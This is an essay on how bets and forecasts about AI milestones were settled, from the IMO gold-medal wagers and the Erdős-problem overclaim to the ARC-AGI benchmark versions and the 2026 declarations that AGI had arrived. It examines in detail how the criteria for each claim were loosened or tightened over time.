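On an ordinary reading of the terms, Barnett and Besiroglu lost in July 2025, 28 months after Barnett conceded. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad that month, which was the second milestone met after reported scores on MATH passed 90 percent in 2024. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold still gave the pair an 8 percent chance of winning.

Someone determined not to pay could have disputed every milestone but one. The terms exclude results from any model that saw the test problems during training, which outsiders can rarely check. Readers of the bet disagreed about whether models had seen the MATH problems. The olympiad problems were new that month, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

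The other doubtful cases depend on small points of wording. The best models averaged about 90 percent on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80 percent in every subject. The official answers contain many mistakes, particularly in virology, so a model could answer every question in a subject correctly and still score below the threshold. No company came close to 10³⁰ operations. Several companies were training models on hardware that cost well over $1 billion, but Barnett had explained in 2023 that the $1 billion referred to the cost of a single training run. Public estimates for the largest runs were still in the hundreds of millions. Developers had mostly moved from APPS to newer programming tests. Barnett had half expected this, and joked on Manifold that he might be saved if people stopped publishing on all the benchmarks in the bet.

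The count could therefore be anywhere from one to five, and Barnett and Besiroglu would have won if it were one. When Barnett conceded, he said that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality, which wouldn't be very interesting.

### Early settlements and missing judges

Alexander concluded from his supposed victory in 2022 that AI was progressing faster than expected. That victory would also have confirmed his original forecast that the problem would disappear within a few months. The problem actually lasted about thirty months, even by his own count of the Imagen 3 pictures. He won the bet even though his original forecast was far too optimistic, and the result alone doesn't show that.

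Barnett's concession can mislead people in the same direction. In March 2023 AI had not clearly met any of the seven milestones. His concession was a forecast that he would lose the bet, and a good one. That he paid money is a reason to think he meant it. But if we record March 2023 as the date when AI passed his test, we date its progress more than two years too early. One of the people he paid seemed to recognize that the concession was only a forecast, and accepted the money while reserving the right to return it if the forecast proved wrong.

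Alexander's bet did have a judge, Gwern, but Alexander left that part out when he quoted the terms in his 2022 announcement. He also declared victory without consulting Vitor. A judge could have stopped him only if the terms had also barred either man from announcing a result before the judge ruled.

The published terms of the other bet name no overall judge, although one of the people who accepted it asked for one. Barnett would probably still have lost with a judge, but he might have waited to concede. He wrote that he was considering conceding because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". A reader had just suggested that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet the $1 billion milestone, and Barnett had to explain why it wouldn't. A judge could have dealt with such claims and published an official count on 1 January 2026. Barnett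 and Besiroglu did plan to consult an outsider if anyone disputed the robot milestone. They would email the first author of the paper, blog post or video in question and ask whether the system met the bet's conditions. That author would have decided the dispute despite having an obvious interest in saying yes.

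## Mathematics: from olympiad medals to open problems

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. In this yearly contest, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8 percent win gold. Other people had also put probabilities on AI reaching this standard, and some had defined it quite precisely. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced a much bigger success in mathematics that had not happened, but by spring 2026 AI was solving open problems.

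### Odds on a gold medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, argued about the medal in November 2021. Yudkowsky thought AI might advance in sudden jumps, and Christiano expected smoother progress. The medal was one of the few near-term events they could find on which they disagreed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 percent, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16 percent.

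Christiano, who had been at the olympiad in 2008, first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate the same week, after looking up some real problems and the scores that earn medals. He later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

It would be easy to retell this as the story of how Yudkowsky predicted the gold medal. But he never raised his figure, so Christiano treated it as 16 percent exactly, and on that figure Yudkowsky also thought the medal would probably not happen. Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each of them should get. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the true outcome twice the probability that Christiano gave it, which is worth

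log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If AI failed, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He first wrote that one bit should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight as a forecaster. He then withdrew this as a general rule because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. It might raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. A silver or bronze would change neither. Few forecasters do this, and it makes it much harder to dismiss the test afterwards as meaningless.

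A 2022 forecasting tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The experts gave the eventual outcome an 8.6 percent chance, close to Christiano's figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance.

One of the best forecasts came from a commenter on Christiano's post who had won a silver medal in 2016 and had since helped to judge a harder contest. Christiano had given an AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold and a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. The commenter thought the gap should be much wider, because in a year like 2015 a specialised program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hard combinatorics problem at the end. In 2025, AI systems scored exactly 35 points and missed the combinatorics problem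 at the end, although they were language models rather than specialised programs.

### The strict rules and the two results

Christiano took his time limit and several other conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for testing AI on the olympiad. The AI would receive the problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and would have to answer in Lean too. It could use any amount of computing power, but it would have only as much time as students get, no internet access and no partial credit. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. The organisers called these rules a preliminary proposal.

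In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, graded the solutions. Gowers said that one of the constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

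The single missing point understates the shortfall. Under the Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit, scores go up in sevens, so the systems were one whole problem short. Christiano had given a 4 percent chance to AI solving the "hardest problem," and he had written a rule for choosing it. It would normally be problem 6, but if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, it would be problem 3, because he expected machines to find combinatorics harder. The 2024 contest fitted the exception, so the 4 percent event did not happen: the systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but failed problem 3. Without the rule, people could have argued for months about whether the event had occurred.

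A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold, both solving the same five problems and failing the sixth. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* recounts that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Both models worked from the official questions and answered in ordinary prose. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers by the criteria they use for students, but did not examine the system that produced them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google had trained the model further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

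OpenAI stayed outside the official process. Three former medallists graded its answers and all agreed on the scores, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. The company's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, described the conditions as two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet.

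| Grand Challenge rule | Google, 2024 | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold without partial credit | No, four problems | Yes, five problems | Yes, five problems |
| Problems and proofs in Lean | Yes, except geometry | No | No |
| Same time as students | No, up to three days | Yes | Yes |
| Open source before the contest | No | No | No |

Systems that did use Lean also entered in 2025. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that its system officially scored 30, equivalent to silver, after three days of work, and proved all of the first five problems after a longer search. Harmonic's system, which also writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems as the Google and OpenAI systems.

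### How the forecasts resolved

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market then stood at 45 percent. The AI had to exist before 15 July, keep to the students' time limit and solve enough problems completely. It could write in Lean or in prose. Its makers could grade its answers themselves if their marking looked defensible, but they could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He did not require the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky had rejected that condition in 2021, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real capability.

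Both men had therefore dropped parts of the Grand Challenge before they knew the result, and Christiano's changes made it easier for him to lose. After the contest, he confirmed that AI had met the criterion, and the market resolved to yes.

Other questions about the same contest had different outcomes. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, on the betting site Polymarket, sounded the most general, but its outcome depended on whether the Grand Challenge or a separate prize for open models recognised a winner. Its last traders priced "yes" at about a tenth of a cent on the dollar, months after two AI systems had reached gold. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was also related to the Grand Challenge, but its own rules allowed either formal or informal proofs.

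| Forecast or question | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | An AI built before the contest | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Gold-level performance | Counted as met in July 2025 |
| *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* | An AI the public could already use | No |
| *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* | Recognition by the Grand Challenge or the prize | Priced at almost certain "no" |
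| Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) | An open-source AI | Still open in September 2025 |

The question about public AI was hardest to resolve if someone later found a way of prompting an existing model to earn gold on the 2025 problems, because the solutions would be known by then and could have guided the search. Its author therefore resolved it to no, but promised to pay the losing side double if the same prompting strategy also earned gold or close to it in 2026.

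Lean users also argued about the Grand Challenge. In *gdm claims gold medal*, Thaman (2025) opened the discussion by doubting that a proprietary model could qualify. Another user suggested that the committee "loosen up" on open source and perhaps on Lean, since official graders had now confirmed the answers. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had helped to set the challenge, said the intent was "absolutely to demand" both open source and Lean.

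Buzzard is surely right about the stated criterion. Whether the missing conditions matter otherwise depends on the ability being judged. They matter to someone who wants mathematics that anybody can check and reproduce, but not to someone who only wants to know how good AI is at olympiad problems, because writing a proof in English doesn't make it less clever.

### Whether the medal showed anything new

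Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were little evidence of new capabilities, because the contest's problems were so uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, gave the five problems that the models solved difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, and gave the one they failed a 50, which he calls brutal. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the five solved problems were too easy to reveal a new ability, and the sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch AI did see better reliability, since each model had one submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

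This came three weeks after the medals and could easily be the AI effect, but Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had discussed before the contest which results would be informative. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* warns that AlphaProof might win gold by grinding through five or six problems if few were hard combinatorics, and that this would "grab headlines". Epoch AI also didn't dispute the medal. It said the solved problems didn't require the creativity and abstraction that the hardest ones do, and that people should look for those qualities in other tests.

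In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at that summer's olympiad. In July, several systems scored 42 out of 42.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

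Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found ten solutions, all written by people, in papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions but maintained that finding them was difficult and useful.

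Bubeck was right about that. The papers can be old and obscure, and can use different words for the same problem, so a program that finds them saves mathematicians work. If OpenAI had announced a milestone in searching the literature, nobody would have had much reason to object. Weil loosened the criterion from solving an open problem to finding a published solution to a problem that a website listed as open. He probably misunderstood the word "open", which is a good reason to ask whoever maintains a list what its labels mean before announcing anything.

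The mistake closely resembles one Ashby made in the early days of AI, when he credited Gelernter's program with a new proof that historians trace to Pappus. When Alexander declared victory too early in 2022, AI had at least produced new pictures, and the dispute was over how well they matched the prompts. In the Erdős case, the claimed event had not happened. Anyone who used Weil's post to date AI's first solutions to Erdős problems would have credited a machine with ten results that people had produced.

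### What mathematicians had said to expect

Before 2026, sceptical mathematicians could point out that olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known solutions. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount how quickly this changed. In May 2026 AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. Hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Simon had forecast something more modest for 1967, an important new theorem.

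The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis states that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in mathematics.

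Sixteen months earlier, on the day Google announced its gold medal, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had used this problem to calm people down. To the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, he answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt thought the obstacles to AI doing such research on its own included long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

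That quotation now looks very unlucky out of context, but Litt had asked whether the proof was *clearly* on the horizon, and solving five olympiad problems of easy to medium difficulty didn't make that clear. He also wrote that some or all of the obstacles might soon be solved, or might already have been. He was describing the evidence of July 2025, much as Dreyfus was describing the chess programs of 1965 when he said that none could play even amateur chess. It is unfair to treat either remark as a forecast. Still, anyone who read Litt's comment as a reason to expect slow progress was badly misled.

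In November 2024 Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that a sample of problems from FrontierMath, a new benchmark of extremely hard mathematics, would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". The best score on the benchmark was then 2 percent. Epoch AI reports that it had reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025, almost exactly the median forecast of 40 percent in a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected fast progress. Tao was commenting on some of the harder problems, so the overall score doesn't prove him wrong about those, but it does show that the benchmark as a whole did not resist AIs for several years.

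Planned Obsolescence had also made a harder forecast, giving about a 20 percent chance that in 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or computer science journal. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and the writer was ready to call the forecast beaten. Readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write such a paper. The writer agreed that this made the outcome ambiguous, but considered the forecast "beaten in spirit" because it was mostly meant to be about the mathematics.

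This loosens the criterion, because the forecast had asked for a paper. But the writer had thought the event unlikely, so counting it as met made the forecast look worse. People don't always loosen a criterion to make themselves look right. The readers had also identified a real weakness, which became much more visible in November.

### A proof that nobody can read

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it passed several independent checks within a day. People can confirm that a Lean proof is correct without following it, because the computer checks every step from the axioms to the statement at the top, and they only have to make sure that this statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had also tried to produce a version for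 human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

De Toffoli and Duede think this matters a great deal. They argue that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share those ideas and use them elsewhere, and in principle anyone could check a proof without trusting anyone else. They add that many mathematicians object to AI companies announcing results before the community has reviewed them, and that the Navier–Stokes proof started a heated dispute over how much of it was due to people.

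The introduction to their article calls this a "radical new definition" of proof, which sounds like an admission that the goalposts moved, though the complaint is much older than the Riemann proof. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, mathematicians and philosophers objected that no person could survey the whole argument. Mathematicians eventually accepted the theorem as proved. So De Toffoli and Duede draw on a long-held view about what makes a proof valuable, but they ask for more than mathematicians have required to call a statement a theorem.

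The demands on AI proofs reversed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 olympiad gold medals failed the strictest criterion, which required proofs in Lean, because the models wrote prose that only people could check. When the Riemann proof was written in Lean in 2026, critics wanted prose that people could read. Both demands are reasonable, and a proof could satisfy both. But someone who insisted on whichever one the latest result had missed could go on denying success for a long time.

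A forecast that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would clearly have come true. A forecast that AI would prove it alone is harder to resolve. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that Alpöge proved it with Claude's assistance, while De Toffoli and Duede call it an AI proof. Litt's list of obstacles was about autonomous research, so how far the proof shows that they have been overcome depends on what Alpöge contributed. A forecast that AI would explain *why* the hypothesis is true would not have come true with this release.

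Yates, a mathematician, goes furthest and expects people to look back on the proof as the point at which machines surpassed humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He has a strong case if that endeavour is settling famous questions, but 17 million lines of Lean are not yet evidence that machines can find ideas that other mathematicians can understand and build on.

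## ARC-AGI: a benchmark its makers planned to replace

In 2019, François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test for AI now called ARC-AGI, along with a list of its weaknesses and a plan to keep adding to it. The test accompanied his argument that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills. AI systems have scored very highly on all three versions released so far, and its makers are thinking about what should come next. Some people see these planned changes as moving the goalposts.

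### Coloured grids

A puzzle in the first version shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides across the grid until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. The test-taker works out the rule from the examples, then applies it to a new first grid by drawing the second from scratch, with every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts.

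The puzzles involve no words or facts about the world, only ideas he considered more or less innate, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry. He made every puzzle different and kept 200 of them private so that a program couldn't succeed by storing answers.

Chollet wrote that a program as good as people at these puzzles could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, "a wide range of human-relatable tasks" that would normally require humanlike fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He called the claim "highly speculative", compared it with Allen Newell's disappointed hopes for chess, and said it might fail because of shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. He planned public contests to look for them. He also suggested that an interactive test, in which the test-taker tries things out and gets feedback, might be better.

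### o3 and the 85 percent mark

Language models did badly for five years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. That year Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, whose foundation now runs the benchmark. The grand prize required an open-source program that scored 85 percent without using much computing power.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported two scores for OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that the public hadn't seen. The model got 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing. By ARC Prize's later estimates, the first run cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560, while a person would do one for about $5.

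o3 passed the 85 percent mark but didn't meet the prize's conditions. Running it cost far more than the $10,000 that the public leaderboard allowed, and OpenAI hadn't made it open source. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model. But Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) depended only on the score, so it resolved the same day as o3's result. The median forecast had been July 2026, and the result came before the forecast range began in June 2025. Only four people had answered, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

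Nobody won the grand prize on the first version. In 2025 the contest moved to a harder version, and again nobody reached the 85 percent mark. For 2026 the organisers guaranteed the prize to the best open-source entry, whatever its score. They announced both changes in advance.

### The second version

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a puzzle took people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. Chollet had guessed in December that o3 might score under 30 percent on it. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* counts that result among the reasons to doubt that AGI was very near. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

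No individual is known to have scored the 100 percent often quoted as the human result on this version. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that the figure means at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried each puzzle, solved at least part of it. Expecting a machine to match that figure therefore means comparing it with a group rather than one person. An organiser told Scientific American, in *AI's Achilles Heel*, that the average person scored 66 percent.

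By then companies had a reason to prepare for the test, since four leading AI companies reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical paper on the third version, the foundation says it believes that the models had trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet in its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's own colour code.

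That shows the model had learned the format, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice. Chollet's own test turned out to allow what he had objected to in 2019, when he wrote that nobody should be able to "buy" performance on such a test with unlimited training data. So he didn't invent this objection to explain away a good result.

### Games without instructions

The third version, which came out on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. For each level, a model that takes *a* actions when the human baseline is *h* originally scored

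S = min(1, h/a)²

so a model that needed ten times as many actions as the baseline got 1 percent for the level. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These figures are on different scales. The first means that at least two of about ten testers beat each game, while the second measures efficiency. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Those results add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on those games under the scoring used for AI.

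The low scores weren't just a product of the formula, so momom2 goes too far in *momom2's Shortform* by calling the comparison "basically p-hacking" (choosing the analysis that gives the result one wants). In the technical paper's example of a five-level game, a perfectly played first level is worth a fifteenth of the game's score. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent, equivalent to about three such levels across all 55 games in the set. The models could hardly play, but the headline did make ordinary people look much better at the games than they were.

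The foundation soon made the scoring slightly more generous. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline moved from the second-best human tester to the median one, because one lucky run could set the standard for a level. The update also let very efficient play on one level make up for poor play on another. The new scoring raised scores by about half a percentage point, and a score of 100 percent now meant that an AI matched typical successful players instead of nearly the best.

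### What the model may remember

A model's score on these games depends heavily on its harness, the software that controls what it sees and remembers during a test. OpenAI described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Under the standard harness, its GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the 64 × 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures.

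The adapted harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with and without these changes and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
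|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, July 2026 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off, September | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79 | – |

(All scores are percentages. Except for GPT-5.6 Sol's, they come from games that the public hasn't seen. The November figures are from Mowshowitz, who gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.)

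The strangest result is in the second row, where the adapted harness nearly tripled the score with reasoning off, even though there should have been little private reasoning to keep. Better memory of the game itself probably caused much of the gain.

One argument for the standard score is that the foundation committed to it from the start. Its technical paper promised that official scores would use no special harness, and it gave a good reason. With a harness that Duke University researchers built after seeing a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Such a score partly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. The standard harness also treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 percent against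 GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, mixed the two harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a huge improvement. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

The Duke example doesn't count against the adapted harness, though, because that harness contains no advice about the games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their thinking from the previous move, and most would have done much worse without that.

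According to the technical paper, "an AI system" beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency, on average, across private games it is seeing for the first time. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 percent of levels. The foundation ran it on only half of the private games, since it keeps the other half for its contest, but wrote that "Astra clears this bar". So Astra has passed the benchmark by its stated criterion. A forecast that specified the standard harness would still have been unresolved in November, when the best score with that harness was 79 percent. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses, which relaxes its original policy in favour of AI systems.

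Weaker models may have been close to passing too. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, reports that the Strands general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. That would be impressive on the private games but much less so on the public ones, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100 percent on those by replaying human moves.

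### What the makers said about AGI

In September the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, adding that it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Those words appear in neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper. They may have come up at the launch event, but there is better evidence that the position was old. On the day of o3's result in December 2024, Chollet wrote, "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". That was the day of the success on the first version, and we have only his word that he and his colleagues had repeated the point dozens of times that year. But he wrote it well before any machine succeeded on the second or third version.

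"You'll know AGI is here," he also wrote, when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This is a criterion, but it has no deadline, and no one is assigned to judge whether it has been met. A team that can't think of such a task may have run out of ideas, so its failure wouldn't show that AGI has arrived.

The foundation has sometimes been less careful about what failure shows. In April 2026 it published its human data with the statement, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It can consistently treat failure as proof that AGI is absent while denying that success proves it is present, just as failing an eye test can disqualify a would-be pilot though passing it isn't enough to become one. But ARC-AGI scores could then only be used against a claim of AGI, and readers who took the statement at face value might understandably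 have expected closing the gap between AI and humans to count as proof of AGI.

### A published rule for moving the goalposts

A FutureTimeline forum member predicted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* that models would start scoring high on the third version, believers would announce AGI, cynics would scoff, and Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, then release a fourth version.

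That is roughly what has happened, but it doesn't amount to tightening a criterion after it was met. Work on the second version began in 2022, when the best language models could solve almost none of the first version's tasks. Chollet announced the third in December 2024, before the second was released. The technical paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. The old scores also stay on the record, and nobody at the foundation denies that o3 passed 85 percent or that Astra beat the games.

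In February 2026, Chollet expected models to master the third version in about a year, depending on how hard companies aimed at it. He later acknowledged that they took about half that time after the launch, in a post that readers quote in a forum discussion opened by intenex. The foundation likewise admitted that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

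Even with a public rule, people can use the scores unfairly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the makers picked tasks that current AI was bad at, so the forum post about o3's 3 percent overstated the significance of a low score at launch. Someone who called the first version the real test of intelligence in 2023, but now cites only the latest one, has still moved the goalposts. Forecasts also have to name a version, because "AI will beat ARC-AGI" may otherwise never resolve.

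The fourth version may depart from the foundation's rule that tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI. In September the foundation said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Most people can't do either on request. A version that required things ordinary people find hard might be a very useful benchmark, but it would no longer test for the gap between people and AI on easy tasks, which Chollet said in 2024 would show that AGI had not arrived.

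## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the same day the model's near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's games were published by ARC Prize. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Some critics thought the two men were lowering the standard to promote a product. Other researchers thought AI had met the original standard years before and that people had been raising it ever since.

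### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was more careful than the headlines suggested. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In another account of the briefing, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

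Brockman had been more definite before the launch, in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." That remark could turn out to be wrong if Astra lacks abilities that any sensible definition requires, whereas nobody could show that a spiritual concept had failed to arrive. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. OpenAI doesn't make this claim at every launch, though. A Metaculus question on whether the company would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release resolved as no.

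Huang was blunter in a post of a few short sentences, which appears in full in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026). He mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that OpenAI used to train Astra, states "AGI has arrived", and adds that another 400,000 processors are coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of an AI agent called OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, though intelligence limited to certain tasks is hardly general. His interest in selling chips doesn't make his claim false, but he gave no criterion for judging it.

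### What the term meant at first

By 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, some researchers who wanted to return to the field's original ambition planned a book in 2001 but couldn't find a title. They rejected "Real AI" and in 2002 settled on "artificial general intelligence", a suggestion from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. A few years later the physicist Mark Gubrud joined one of their online discussions and said he had used the term first. He had used it in 1997, in a paper on automated arms production and the dangers of new technology.

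Gubrud used "AGI" to mean AI that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Legg's group mostly wanted to distinguish AGI from programs that did only one thing. The term therefore had both a strict and a loose sense almost from the start, and people on either side of the debate can claim to be using the original meaning.

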